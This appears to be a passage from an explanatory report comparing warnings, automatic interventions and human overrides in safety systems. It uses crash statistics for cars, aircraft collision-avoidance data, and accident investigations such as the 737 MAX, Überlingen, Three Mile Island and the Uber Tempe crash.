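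The ventilator in ACTiVE requires less human intervention when one of its own tests goes wrong. It can gradually reduce its support to test whether a patient is ready to breathe alone. If breathing falters or oxygen drops, it automatically restores the previous level and records the change. This fallback works because the earlier settings were supporting the patient minutes before and the ventilator can restore them at once. An insulin pump can return to its earlier rate just as quickly, but the insulin it has delivered in the meantime keeps acting. Clinicians choose the ventilator's initial targets, which differ for a patient with a brain injury and one with chronic lung disease, and can override the settings at any time.

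## Records of cars and aircraft that warn, and of those that act

A closed-loop pump differs from manual treatment in many ways, so its trials can't show how much of the benefit comes from not waiting for a person to act. Cars and aircraft allow a cleaner comparison, because manufacturers have often sold the same protection in two versions, one that warns the driver or pilot of a danger and one that responds to it automatically.

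### Braking for the car in front

*Forward collision warning* sounds an alarm when a car is about to run into the vehicle ahead. *Automatic emergency braking* applies the brakes if the driver doesn't. The founding comparison is Cicchino (2017), *Effectiveness of forward collision warning and autonomous emergency braking systems*, from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body that US car insurers fund. It used police reports from 22 states to compare cars with these systems to similar cars without them. One kind of automatic braking worked only up to 19 miles per hour and gave no warning first.

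| Change in crash rate | Warning only | Low-speed braking, no warning | Warning and braking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Running into the car ahead | −27% | −43% | −50% |
| Running into the car ahead, with injuries | −20% | −45% | −56% |
| Being hit from behind | −13% | −12% | +20% |

With a warning alone, crashes with injuries fell to 80% of the usual rate. With braking as well, they fell to 44%, a further drop of almost half. Even the low-speed system, which did nothing on fast roads, reduced these crashes more than the warning did. Evidently many drivers responded to the alarm in time, but many others did not. The comparison is imperfect because the systems came on different models and their sensors may not have been equally good.

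Automatic braking increases a car's risk of being hit from behind. Some of these crashes presumably happen when the car brakes for a real obstacle and the driver behind doesn't stop. Others may happen when the car brakes for no good reason. Suppose a group of cars without either system would run into the car ahead 100 times and be hit from behind 100 times. On Cicchino's figures, a warning alone would reduce the total from 200 crashes to 160, while a warning with automatic braking would reduce it only to 170.

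Warnings do better than automatic braking by that count, but it would be rash to disable automatic braking for that reason, because a dented bumper and a broken neck count equally. Cars with automatic braking should also be hit from behind less often as the system spreads, because a following car that has it is more likely to stop in time.

It is harder to establish how often cars brake needlessly. Police don't file a report when a car brakes for a shadow on an empty road, so crash data include only the needless stops that end in a collision.

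### How far did the cars drive?

Crash counts mean little without a measure of *exposure*, the amount of driving during which a crash could have happened. Cicchino divided crashes by the number of years the cars were insured, and mostly compared cars of the same model with and without the optional system. Self-selection may bias this comparison, since people who pay extra for a safety system may drive more carefully.

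*Real-world Effectiveness of Advanced Driver Assistance Systems on Injury Crashes* (2025) is the largest recent analysis. It was produced by PARTS, a partnership between carmakers and the US road safety regulator, and linked factory records for 98 million vehicles to police reports from 16 states. It had no mileage data, so it estimated how much each group drove from how often its vehicles were hit from behind, a type of crash that the system shouldn't affect. This method is called *quasi-induced exposure*.

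Suppose that cars without automatic braking hit the vehicle ahead 100 times and are hit from behind 100 times, while cars with it hit the vehicle ahead 60 times and are hit from behind 120 times. The ratio of front hits to rear hits falls from 1 to 0.5, so the method gives a reduction of 50%. But if both groups drove equally far and the braking caused the 20 extra hits from behind, the true reduction is only 40%.

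PARTS found that automatic braking reduced front-to-rear crashes by 49%. If automatic braking still made cars 20% more likely to be hit from behind, as Cicchino found in older cars, the true figure would be about 39%, which is still a large benefit. PARTS defends its measure of exposure by citing research that used actual mileage. The estimated reduction was 55% for crashes with moderate or worse injuries and 42% for serious or fatal ones. PARTS suggests that the worst crashes more often involve high speeds or impaired drivers, which the systems can't always handle.

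PARTS didn't analyse warnings without braking because too few newer cars have only a warning, but it did compare warnings with and without automatic steering for cars that drift off the road. A lane-departure warning alone reduced these crashes by 2%, which could be chance, and a warning plus automatic steering reduced them by 5%. For moderate or worse injuries, the reductions were 5% with the warning alone, which could also be chance, and 9% with both. The intervals overlap, so this is only weak evidence that adding automatic steering is better than a warning alone. Drivers use lane-keeping systems less than the other features, and the factory records don't show whether a system was on at the time of the crash, so steering assistance may do more for the drivers who leave it on.

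Automatic braking for pedestrians and cyclists reduced crashes with them by only 8.5%. A pedestrian can step out so late that even immediate braking can't stop the car in time, but PARTS's data can't show whether that explains the small effect.

Warnings may be worth more where replacing the vehicle is expensive. *Effectiveness of front crash prevention systems*, an IIHS study of heavy trucks on US highways, found that both warnings and automatic braking prevented trucks from running into other vehicles. Owners can add some of the warning systems to trucks they already have.

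### Pulling up at the last moment

The Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) on the F-16 fighter has a digital map of the terrain. It continually calculates the path the jet would take if it rolled upright and pulled up hard at that moment. As long as this escape path clears the ground by a set margin, the system does nothing. When the clearance is about to fall below that margin, the system takes control, flies the escape path, and returns control to the pilot once the jet is clear.

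Its designers' first aim was to do no harm, their second was not to impede the pilot, and their third was to prevent collisions. They put collisions last because fighter pilots fly low and dive at the ground on purpose. Pilots would want to switch off a system that kept interrupting them, and it couldn't protect them once it was off. Defence Blog reports that the system runs in the background and has a pilot override. A conscious pilot is therefore on the loop.

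A warning can't wait until the last moment, because the pilot needs time to react. Suppose a jet is losing 100 metres of height every second and needs 300 metres to pull out of a dive. An automatic system can wait until the jet is at 300 metres, but a warning that gives the pilot three seconds to react has to sound at 600 metres. If the pilot always intended to pull out at 450 metres, the warning sounds on every practice attack and the automatic system never activates. Removing the human step therefore reduces false activations as well as delay, because the system can wait until the danger is more certain.

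Pilots who have heard dozens of needless warnings may not react to a real one. They also can't react if they pass out, which can happen when a hard turn drains too much blood from the brain. *Auto-GCAS Saves Unconscious F-16 Pilot* (Jackman, 2016) describes cockpit-display video of such a case, which counted as the fourth confirmed save by Auto-GCAS.

The Air Force Research Laboratory's *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance* credits Auto GCAS with saving 11 aircraft and 12 pilots since September 2014. That count is undated and may have risen. The laboratory attributes 75% of F-16 deaths to flying a working aircraft into the ground, and says the system can prevent 98% of such accidents, which is an estimate rather than an observed rate.

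Nobody can observe a crash that didn't happen, so each save has to be inferred. The inference is easy when the pilot was unconscious. When the pilot was awake, the system's late trigger supports the inference, because a person would have had almost no time left to recover, provided that the system calculated the escape path correctly. There is much more doubt about what a driver would have done when a car brakes a second early.

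Warnings have worked far better in airliners. NBAA (2026), the trade association for US business aviation, credits terrain warnings with a 98% fall in cases of airliners flying into the ground over two decades. Better navigation and training probably contributed. An airliner also usually approaches high ground less steeply than a diving fighter, and it has a second pilot who can respond. However, NBAA counts 38 accidents from 2017 to 2025 in which business jets or turboprops flew into the ground, with 114 deaths. It is surveying operators about how crews respond to the warnings.

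### Advisories that pilots must fly by hand

Airliners also carry a traffic alert and collision avoidance system (TCAS), which tracks nearby aircraft. If another aircraft comes dangerously close, TCAS issues a *resolution advisory*, an instruction to climb, descend, level off or otherwise control the aircraft's vertical speed. When both aircraft receive one, the two systems coordinate their instructions.

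Under the usual rule, set out in guidance from IATA, the airlines' trade association, pilots disconnect the autopilot and fly the collision-avoidance advisory by hand, even against an instruction from air traffic control. In the Überlingen collision of 2002, one crew obeyed the controller instead. The rule has pilots carry out the manoeuvre but leaves them little to decide, and they are expected to start it within five seconds.

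Michalski and Drozdowski (2022), in *The assessment of pilot compliance with TCAS RAs*, checked how well they do this. The two worked at Eurocontrol, the European air traffic organisation, and used a year of radar recordings from the busiest part of European airspace. They examined 1,176 advisories that lasted at least eight seconds, and scored them in two ways. *Assessment of Pilot Compliance with TCAS RA Using Radar Data* summarises the results:

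| | Strict method | Method that allows for reaction time |
|---|---|---|
| Followed correctly after 8 seconds | 38% | 55% |
| Followed correctly after 12 seconds | 55% | 54% |
| Flown in the opposite direction after 8 seconds | 34% | 1% |
| Flown in the opposite direction after 12 seconds | 17% | 1% |

A calculation explains much of the gap between the two figures for opposite responses. Suppose an aircraft is descending at 1,500 feet per minute when TCAS issues an advisory to climb at 1,500. The pilot takes the permitted five seconds to react, then changes the vertical speed at the expected rate, about 483 feet per minute every second. Eight seconds after the advisory, the aircraft is still descending at about 50 feet per minute. It takes a little over 11 seconds to reach the required climb, so the strict method can mark down a pilot who responded correctly.

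Both methods show that pilots had correctly followed only about 55% of the advisories after 12 seconds. The rate was lower for climb and descend instructions. Airbus' *Safe Handling of TCAS Alerts*, drawing on an earlier edition of the Eurocontrol study, reports that crews flew 34% of these correctly and manoeuvred too weakly in 44%, so most failures were weak responses rather than refusals. Weak responses still matter, since Michalski and Drozdowski found that aircraft passed each other with more vertical separation when pilots had followed the advisory.

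The radar data can't show why a crew did not comply. Some pilots may have seen the other aircraft and judged that there was no danger. They may often be right, because about 65% of the advisories were only instructions to level off. TCAS projects the current climb or descent forward and doesn't account for an aircraft that is about to level off anyway. Airbus has added a function that slows the climb or descent earlier near another aircraft, which reduces the number of these advisories. Preventing false alarms in this way seems better than training pilots to obey them faster.

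Some crews couldn't have received an advisory. In two weeks of airline traffic, 0.6% of flights spent at least five minutes in a mode that gives no advisories, probably in most cases because the crew had chosen the wrong setting. TCAS wasn't operating on another 1.4% of flights.

### Letting the autopilot fly the advisory

Airbus has also connected TCAS to the autopilot, which can fly the manoeuvre while the pilots watch. The pilots move from in the loop to on the loop, since they can disconnect the autopilot at any time and fly by hand. Airbus analysed more than 130,000 flights by its A350 and A380 aircraft and found that crews left the autopilot on in 91% of advisories. Advisories are rare, about one per 7,000 flight hours in the Eurocontrol data, so the 91% may be based on a fairly small number of events. It also measures only crews' acceptance of the system, not its effect on collisions.

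A simulation gives a better idea of the safety benefit. In its *VR-APFD Validation report for automatic responses to ACAS RA* (2011), SESAR, a European air traffic research programme, modelled the effect of giving every aircraft with TCAS this connection. It assumed that 20% of pilots now ignore advisories and that the others respond perfectly. With this mix of pilots flying by hand, the risk of collision was 32.3% of what it would be without TCAS. The table gives the same measure with automatic responses.

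| Delay before the autopilot acts | Pilots who ignored advisories still prevent a response | The autopilot flies every advisory |
|---|---|---|
| 3 seconds | 30.3% | 11.6% |
| 4 seconds | 30.9% | 12.5% |
| 5 seconds | 33.0% | 15.5% |
| 7 seconds | 38.6% | 22.9% |

In the model, most of the benefit of an automatic response comes from following every advisory. Doing so reduced the remaining risk from 32.3% to 12.5%, while cutting the response time to four seconds reduced it only to 30.9%. An autopilot that took seven seconds to respond was worse than today's pilots unless it also followed the advisories they would have ignored. The benefit of following every advisory depends on the assumption that one pilot in five does nothing, and on pilots leaving the automatic response on.

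Airlines have been slow to adopt AP/FD TCAS. According to *Autopilot/Flight Director (AP/FD) TCAS capability*, only 33% of A330s and 31% of A320-family aircraft had the function in September 2021, although every new one came with it. Airbus notes that many of the older aircraft already had the necessary equipment and only needed the function activated.

### A landing with conscious pilots

If the pilot of a small aircraft is incapacitated, Garmin's Autoland can choose an airport, radio air traffic control, fly there and land. RTTNews' *Garmin Autoland makes first real world emergency landing after in flight crisis* reports that around 1,700 aircraft have the system.

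Garmin Autoland made its first emergency landing outside testing on 20 December 2025, with both pilots conscious. A Beechcraft King Air carrying two pilots and no passengers lost cabin pressure over Colorado, at 23,000 feet according to AVweb's *Garmin Autoland Activation Was Crew Decision*. The pilots put on their oxygen masks. AIN (2026) reports that Autoland engaged automatically when the cabin air became too thin, and that the crew left it on out of "conservative judgment". The aircraft landed safely near Denver.

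Thin air is a good reason for a machine to act without asking, because people short of oxygen often don't notice that they are thinking badly, which makes a pilot's veto unreliable. These two pilots had masks and could probably have landed the aircraft themselves. The flight proves that Autoland can complete an emergency landing, but it isn't clear that Autoland saved them.

Communication went less well. AOPA's *King Air autolands in Colorado* reports that Autoland declared a "pilot incapacitation" emergency by radio. Anyone listening would have concluded that both pilots were unconscious. The operator later explained that the message was part of the system's normal alerts. Autoland had measured the cabin pressure but not the pilots' condition. A controller who believes nobody in the cockpit can answer may stop calling the crew, which would matter if they later decided to take over.

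### Cars without a driver

Waymo's robotaxis have nobody at the wheel. Waymo reports that they had driven 271.3 million miles this way by the end of June 2026, with 82% fewer injury crashes than human drivers would have had over the same distance (0.67 per million miles, compared with 3.77). They had 95% fewer crashes involving a serious injury or death, or about 3 where human drivers would have had 58.

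Waymo made this comparison itself, so its method deserves scrutiny. It took human crash rates from police records in the counties where it operates, left out freeways, and gave more weight to the areas where its cars drive most. It also raised the human rate to allow for the 32% of injury crashes that people are thought not to report. That adjustment favours Waymo, but without it the human rate would still be about 2.56 per million miles, and Waymo's would be 74% lower.

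An outside study, IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), also found fewer crashes. It covers about 50 million driverless miles from 2021 to 2024. It excludes duplicate reports and minor scrapes, and counts only crashes that a reasonable person would have reported to the police. Waymo's cars had 68% fewer of these crashes than human drivers, and 81% fewer crashes with injuries. The reduction in all counted crashes was only 35% in San Francisco, and in Austin Waymo's crash rate was 4% higher than that of human drivers, though on a small sample. IIHS depended on Waymo for the mileage. Other companies don't publish their mileage, so nobody outside those companies can calculate their crash rates.

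The human benchmark includes drunk drivers, exhausted drivers and people in old cars without automatic braking. Waymo acknowledges that it can't calculate a comparable crash rate for sober, attentive drivers, because nobody knows how many miles they drive. The results also come only from urban roads that the company has mapped in advance (Quartz, 2026).

The comparison also doesn't isolate the effect of the human step. Waymo cars differ from ordinary cars in their sensors and driving habits, so their record can't show how much of the benefit comes from faster reactions. The types of crash offer a hint. Injury crashes at intersections were 96% below the human benchmark, but front-to-rear crashes were only 48% below it. Those figures count crashes regardless of fault, and a robotaxi can do little to avoid being hit from behind.

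### What the remote staff can do

Waymo employs people to help its cars remotely, a service it calls fleet response. According to the company, a car that can't interpret a scene, such as a row of traffic cones across its lane, can send these staff a question. They look at the camera images, answer, and propose a path if necessary. They do not steer or brake the car, which continues to drive itself and may reject the proposed path.

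This means that the response to a sudden emergency does not depend on them, and they would be of little use in one. At 30 miles per hour a car travels about 13 metres every second. The fastest driver in Eriksson and Stanton's simulator took 1.9 seconds to resume control. If someone at a remote desk reacted as fast, the car would travel 25 metres in that time, even with no delay in the video link.

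A car that has stopped at the cones has much more time to wait for a person, whose answer may be better than the machine's guess. The injury figures include the effect of any help the staff gave, so they describe the cars and the staff together. They don't include the harm that waiting can do to other people, such as when the stopped car is blocking an ambulance.

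## Accident investigations

Accident investigators use flight recorders, computer logs and interviews to reconstruct what people were doing in the seconds when a response was still possible, which crash rates seldom show. They can often tell whether anyone had the time, information and controls to prevent the harm.

### A nose-down command every fifteen seconds

Boeing's 737 MAX had larger engines than earlier 737s, and in some conditions the engines tended to push the nose up. Boeing added software, the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), that tilted the horizontal tail to bring the nose down. The US National Transportation Safety Board explains how it worked in *Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process* (2019). The aircraft had two sensors for the *angle of attack*, the angle at which the wing meets the air, and a high reading from one of them was enough to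 trigger MCAS. MCAS worked only while a pilot was flying by hand with the wing flaps retracted. Pilots could stop it with a switch on the control wheel, but if the reading stayed high, it started again five seconds after they released the switch.

The Indonesian transport safety committee's *2018 035 PK LQP Final Report* (KNKT, 2019) describes how Lion Air flight 610 left Jakarta on 29 October 2018 with a left angle-of-attack sensor that read 21 degrees too high. As the nose lifted off the runway, the captain's control column began to shake, a stall warning. Messages then warned that the two pilots' airspeed and altitude readings disagreed. About two minutes after take-off the crew retracted the flaps, and the tail trimmed the nose down for ten seconds. They briefly extended the flaps again, then retracted them. Over the next five minutes the automatic trim system MCAS pushed the nose down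 21 times, about once every 15 seconds, and each time the captain trimmed it back up.

Meanwhile, the first officer was looking for a checklist and answering a controller, who gave the flight eight heading changes. The captain had mostly kept the trim, the tail setting that holds the nose up or down, at around 5 units. The captain then asked the first officer to take over, without mentioning how much nose-up trim the aircraft needed. The table covers the minute after the first officer said "I have control".

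| Seconds after the handover | Automatic nose-down trim | First officer's nose-up trim | Lowest trim setting | Pull on the control column |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 8 s | 1 s | 3.4 | not given |
| 21 | 3 s | 5 s | 2.9 | 29 kg |
| 33 | 8 s | 2 s | 1.3 | 37 kg |
| 49 | 4 s | 2 s | 0.3 | 42 kg |

The recording stopped at 60 seconds, when the aircraft hit the sea. All 189 people on board died. The first officer had trimmed for a total of 10 seconds, while the automatic trim had run for 23 seconds in the opposite direction.

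KNKT criticised both pilots. The captain had not explained the problem, and the first officer's training records already showed difficulty handling the aircraft. But KNKT also found the design and certification of MCAS inadequate, and neither the manuals nor the training mentioned the system. The pilots were on the loop and interrupted MCAS more than twenty times. An override that someone has to repeat every 15 seconds takes up most of that person's attention, and it fails as soon as someone who doesn't know about it takes over.

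Boeing assumed that pilots would recognise a failure within one second and react within three more, according to the Indian news site ThePrint. The day before the accident, a different crew flew the same aircraft with the same fault and took three minutes and 40 seconds to work out what was happening and shut MCAS off. The comparison with Boeing's assumption is a little unfair, because that crew could hold the aircraft with the trim switch in the meantime. But even using the switch took the accident crew as long as eight seconds.

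The assumption that pilots would step in after three seconds also made the machine's fault look less serious, because it left no reason to study what happened later. According to Anchorage Daily News' *Indonesia's devastating final report blames Boeing 737 MAX design* (2019), Boeing's engineers considered only three seconds of MCAS movement, up to 0.81 degrees, and no repeated activations. The NTSB describes simulator tests that moved the tail to MCAS's full limit, so the accounts differ on how far the engineers let it move. Boeing ran those tests without simulating a faulty sensor, so the test pilots felt the nose drop but did not have to deal with a shaking column or conflicting instruments. Based on such tests, Boeing classed the hazard as "major", two grades below "catastrophic".

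Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 crashed on 10 March 2019 with 157 people on board. The left sensor suddenly read 59 degrees higher than the right one, and MCAS pushed the nose down twice. The crew then correctly used the cut-out switches, which stop the automatic trim but also disconnect the pilots' electric trim. The tail was still set nose-down, so they had to keep pulling on the column and could correct the setting only by hand. About half a minute before impact, the recorded data suggest, they switched the electric trim back on and used it twice, briefly; MCAS activated again five seconds later.

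Switching a machine off can work as designed and still come too late if it leaves the machine's last action in place and removes the quickest way to undo it.

Investigators disagreed about how much the crew contributed to the crash of Ethiopian flight 302. Fear of Landing's *Controversy Surrounds Final Report on Ethiopian flight 302* quotes the Ethiopian finding that MCAS's repeated commands were the only probable cause. The NTSB wanted the crew's handling added. It also objected that Boeing had sent every operator information about MCAS four months before the crash, and thought a bird had probably broken the sensor. Whether the pilots were in a moral crumple zone, blamed for a failure they had little control over, depends partly on how much a bulletin can prepare a crew for such an emergency. The NTSB's own report on Boeing's assumptions suggests that a bulletin can't do much, since the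 report recommends that designers test crews against all the alarms that one fault can set off.

### A captain who reacted at once

On Qantas flight 72, 119 people were hurt even though the pilot reacted as fast as could reasonably be expected. According to the Australian Transport Safety Bureau (ATSB), the Airbus A330 was cruising at 37,000 feet on 7 October 2008 when one of three units that supply flight data began to send false values in short spikes. The autopilot disconnected two seconds later, and the crew received a stream of warnings, most of them spurious. Two minutes after that, the flight computers suddenly pitched the nose down.

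The captain pulled back on the sidestick immediately, but the aircraft did not respond for about two seconds and fell 150 feet. It then recovered normally after losing 690 feet in all. By then the dive had thrown almost everyone who wasn't wearing a seat belt against the ceiling. A second, gentler dive followed less than three minutes later, with the same delay in response.

Airbus had protected this aircraft against a single bad sensor. The computers compared three angle-of-attack values, and when one of the two they relied on differed from the others, they used a stored value for 1.2 seconds. The method failed only if spikes came 1.2 seconds apart. The ATSB knew of no other case in more than 28 million flight hours on this family of aircraft, and considered a worse outcome from the flaw very unlikely. This failure was far milder than the MAX's because the computers compared sensors, the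 command was brief, and the aircraft was higher than Lion Air 610, which never got much above 5,000 feet.

The injuries occurred before any control input could take effect, so better pilots or a louder alarm could not have prevented them. Fastened seat belts would have helped, because they protect people without anyone having to react, but at least 60 seated passengers were not wearing theirs.

### Authority without information

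During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, crews of the Patriot, an American surface-to-air missile system, shot down two friendly aircraft. Unlike the pilots in the preceding cases, who could feel what the machine was doing, the Patriot crews had only their screens and radios.

On 23 March a Patriot battery in Kuwait destroyed a British Tornado that was returning to base, killing both crew members. The Patriot's computer had classified the aircraft as an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radar, and it seemed to be heading for the battery. The British board of inquiry found that the operators had about one minute to decide whether to fire. They checked for the coded radio reply that identifies a friendly aircraft and got none, probably because the Tornado's equipment had failed. The battery's own communications equipment had not yet arrived from the United States, so its crew lacked the wider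 view of the airspace that other units had.

The operators had full authority to hold fire. But they could check the computer's classification only against the lack of a transponder reply, which was as consistent with a missile as with a Tornado whose transponder had failed. Their approval therefore added very little to the computer's judgement, just as a nurse at a distant desk adds little by reading the same finger-clip sensor as the pump.

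On 2 April another Patriot unit shot down a US Navy F/A-18 and killed its pilot. The Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, later reported that the system worked largely automatically and that the army had trained operators to trust its software. It also counted the Patriot's nine engagements of ballistic missiles in that war as a success. A battery that always waited for better information would have protected the two aircraft but might have let some of those missiles through.

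A minute is still long enough for a radio call if the link works and the person at the other end has more information. Adding a well-informed person to the critical path would most clearly have helped in the Tornado case.

### The driver as the emergency brake

At 9:58 p.m. on 18 March 2018, an Uber test car driving itself through Tempe, Arizona, hit and killed a woman crossing the road with a bicycle. The NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* records that the operator behind the wheel was about 19 minutes into the drive.

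The car detected the woman 5.6 seconds before impact but identified the emergency only 1.2 seconds before impact, according to Smart Cities Dive. In between, the software kept reclassifying her, from a vehicle to an unknown object to a bicycle and back, which kept changing its prediction of her path. Nobody had programmed it to account for people crossing away from a crosswalk.

Even then the car did not brake. Uber's engineers had built in a one-second delay because they worried that false detections would make the car brake violently and unnecessarily. During that second, either the software was supposed to check the danger or the operator was supposed to take over. An alarm sounded when the delay ended, 0.2 seconds before impact.

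A rough calculation shows the effect of the delay. At 43 miles per hour the car covered about 19 metres every second, and hard braking on a dry road could have stopped it in roughly 26 metres. It therefore had to start braking about 1.4 seconds before impact to avoid her. Full braking from 1.2 seconds before impact would have been slightly too late to avoid her, but it would have reduced the collision speed to around 15 miles per hour, compared with the actual 39.

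The car lost more time to interpretation than to the delay. It detected her 4.2 seconds before the last moment it could have stopped fully, and interpretation took up all of that time. Even an alarm at first detection might have come too late, since the median driver in Eriksson and Stanton's simulator took 4.6 seconds to resume control in non-emergency conditions.

The NTSB found that the probable cause was the operator's failure to watch the road because of distraction by a phone. It also blamed Uber for poor risk assessment and poor supervision of its operators. An attentive driver would probably have seen the woman in time. But people rarely watch well for long when a machine is doing the work, and Uber relied on the operator alone to prevent a collision. It had stopped putting a second employee in each test car some months earlier. The investigation's *Vehicle Automation Report* notes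 that the Volvo's factory-fitted emergency braking was not active during the drive. In simulations Volvo ran afterwards, that system avoided the collision in 17 of 20 variations.

Each of these decisions is defensible if one of the other protections works. Two braking systems can interfere with each other, needless stops are dangerous, and a single trained operator may be enough for a car that brakes by itself. Together, the decisions left only a distracted operator and an alarm that sounded 0.2 seconds before impact as protection.

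### Overruling a machine that was right

At the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania, operators cut back an automatic protection system that was working correctly. At 4 a.m. on 28 March 1979, the pumps feeding water to the steam generators stopped, and the reactor shut itself down within seconds. A relief valve opened to reduce the pressure, as designed, but then stuck open, letting cooling water escape. Two minutes into the accident, the emergency pumps started automatically and delivered about 1,000 gallons of water a minute to the cooling system. Two and a half minutes later, the operators switched one pump off and reduced the other to very little flow.

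The operators acted as they did because their instrument showed the water level rising in the pressuriser, a tank connected to the reactor. Their training had taught them never to let the tank fill completely, because they would then lose control of the pressure. But steam was forming in the reactor and pushing water into the tank while the reactor was losing water. A light on the panel seemed to show that the relief valve had closed, but it indicated only that the signal to close it had been sent. More than two hours passed before somebody shut a second valve and stopped the leak.

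The presidential commission on the Three Mile Island accident concluded that it would have been a relatively insignificant incident if the operators had left the emergency cooling on. This seems to support locking operators out, although these operators had much more time than the Lion Air pilots, and a display and a rule from their training misled them. A lock would have saved the reactor that morning, but it would also have prevented operators from stopping pumps that had started for no reason. The commission's findings don't show how often that happens.

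The collision near Überlingen in southern Germany involved a second human authority, an air traffic controller. On the night of 1 July 2002, a Russian Tupolev passenger jet and a Boeing cargo jet were both flying at 36,000 feet on crossing paths. The controller was covering two workstations alone while technicians serviced part of the radar system and the main telephone line was out.

| Seconds before the collision | Event |
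|---|---|
| 43 | The controller tells the Tupolev to descend |
| 36 | The collision-avoidance system (TCAS) tells the Tupolev to climb and the Boeing to descend |
| 29 | The controller repeats the order to the Tupolev, which continues down |
| 13 | The Boeing's crew report by radio that they are descending on a TCAS instruction, but the controller doesn't register it |
| 0 | The aircraft collide at about 34,900 feet, and all 71 people on board die |

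Either the controller or TCAS alone would probably have prevented the collision. If both crews had followed TCAS, one aircraft would have climbed while the other descended. If neither had, the Tupolev would have passed about 1,000 feet below the Boeing. The aircraft collided because the Tupolev crew followed the controller and the Boeing crew followed TCAS, each following a reasonable instruction.

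The controller's screen showed none of the TCAS instructions. A person who can issue commands without knowing what the machine has just commanded is a danger, even when each command makes sense. The rule that pilots follow TCAS settles in advance which command prevails, so crews lose no time deciding at the moment of danger. The rule requires only that both crews follow the same source, not that TCAS always give the better instruction.

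### Too many questions at once

A slow human check can also cause trouble without a crash. On 20 December 2025, a power cut in San Francisco affected about 130,000 homes and businesses and knocked out traffic lights across much of the city. Waymo's cars treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, and Waymo said they crossed more than 7,000 of them that day. But the cars sometimes sent remote staff a request to confirm that it was safe to proceed. So many requests arrived at once that a backlog formed, and cars waiting in the road for a reply added to the congestion. Waymo suspended its service for a time. The company said it had introduced the checks out of caution when its fleet was smaller and would revise them.

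Such a system can fail abruptly. In a hypothetical example, 20 people who each need 30 seconds per question can answer 40 questions a minute. If the cars send 10 questions a minute on a normal evening, hardly any of them wait. If they send 60 a minute during a power cut, the queue grows by 20 a minute. After half an hour it holds 600 cars, and a new question takes 15 minutes to reach the front. Ample staffing on an average day does not show that the system can handle a power cut, because the cars all meet the same problem at once. The wait was also justified only if the confirmation was useful, and the cars crossed thousands of signals on their own, which suggests that many of the checks were unnecessary.

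The next failure involved someone the design had not accounted for. In November 2026 California barred Waymo's driverless cars from freeways after several entered a stretch closed for construction and one tried to get around highway patrol cars that were holding back traffic. Waymo said there were no injuries or collisions, and paused driverless freeway rides nationwide.

The four positions a person can take, from in the loop to out of it, all describe people who are part of the system, such as a driver, a wearer or a remote helper. A patrol officer is outside the system but has legal authority over every vehicle on the road. Human drivers understand that a police car weaving slowly across the lanes means "stay behind me". If a driverless car treats the police car as a slow vehicle to overtake, the officer can stop the driverless car only by physically blocking it, whatever control the company's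 staff may have.

A rule that the car must obey any outside order would be simple but risky, as Überlingen shows, and a malicious person could imitate an officer. Having the car stop and call its remote staff when it can't verify an order seems a sensible compromise for one vehicle. If a whole fleet did this at a large road closure, it would bring back the queue from the power cut.

### Reports about machine-learning devices

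Manufacturers, hospitals and patients send the FDA short reports of medical device malfunctions and injuries. These events seldom get an investigation that runs to hundreds of pages. The FDA's database contains 266 reports from 2015 to October 2021 about devices that demonstrably use machine learning. The main problem was the device itself in 248 reports and how someone used it in the other 18. Patients were harmed in 13% of the device problems and 56% of the use problems.

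The algorithm was the main problem in only about one report in ten. Far more often, the device failed to capture data or captured bad data. A single model of mammography machine accounts for 184 of the reports, but a rough recalculation from the published categories suggests that excluding it changes the ratio very little.

The problems of use include five cases in which people checked a home heart monitor while having a heart attack. The monitor showed a normal rhythm, which may well have been correct, since a heart can beat regularly while an artery is blocked. It detects rhythm disorders but can't detect a heart attack. One of the five people put off going to hospital because of the result. The instructions stated this limit, and the manufacturer attributed all five cases to the user. But a frightened person with chest pain can hardly be expected to remember the difference, and seeing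 "normal" on the screen makes it easy to conclude that they aren't having a heart attack.

The fourfold ratio probably exaggerates the danger of misuse. Manufacturers sent in 241 of the 266 reports, and they must report a malfunction that could cause harm even if nobody was hurt. When a nurse enters a wrong setting and the patient is unharmed, there may be no malfunction to report, and nobody may notice the mistake. Harmless device problems are therefore much more likely to enter the database than harmless mistakes.

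Sorting a report into one category or the other is also less certain than the percentages suggest. *A general framework for governing marketed AI/ML medical devices* gives the example of a blood glucose monitor with 275 reported events, 231 of which the database labels as malfunctions. Many of these seem to have been mistakes by the user, such as testing with expired strips. The paper warns that a large number of reports doesn't necessarily mean a device is dangerous. A device can also have few reports without being safe. *Benefit-Risk Reporting for FDA-Cleared Artificial Intelligence−Enabled Medical Devices* counted 489 reported events among 691 devices, including 30 injuries and one death, all from 36 devices. The other 655 may have worked perfectly, or hardly anyone may have used them, or nobody may have connected a wrong diagnosis with the software.

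Most of these devices produce images or advice and leave the action to a person. The reports are good evidence that people misread such devices, but they can't show whether patients would be safer if the devices acted alone.

### The flight before the crash

On 28 October 2018, a Lion Air crew faced the same faulty sensor, shaking column and nose-down commands as the crew who died in the same aircraft the next morning. The earlier crew had some advantages, because the captain knew that an engineer had just replaced the sensor, and a third pilot in the cockpit noticed that the aircraft was diving. After the captain moved the cut-out switches, the crew flew on to Jakarta with the column shaking for 96 minutes.

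The captain reported the disagreeing instruments but did not mention the shaking column or the cut-out switches. The company's duty pilot saw nothing urgent in the message. An engineer ran tests that could not have revealed a misaligned sensor, then released the aircraft. The crew's written report went to a safety department that was closed for the night. The department acknowledged it at about 8:30 in the morning, two hours after the aircraft had crashed. KNKT later judged the earlier flight to be a serious incident that required its own investigation.

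Other accidents had similar forerunners. In 1977 a relief valve stuck open at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio, and the operators cut back the emergency cooling. The reactor was at low power, they found the leak within about 20 minutes, and no fuel melted. An engineer at the reactor's manufacturer urged the company to warn other plants, but it had not done so by the time of the Three Mile Island accident. In January 2001, 17 months before Überlingen, a controller in Japan told the crew of a jumbo jet to descend while TCAS instructed them to climb. They descended towards another airliner that was following its own TCAS instruction to descend, and narrowly missed it. About 100 people were injured. The data unit that contributed to the dive of Qantas flight 72 had produced the same kind of data spikes on the same aircraft in 2006, without any dive.

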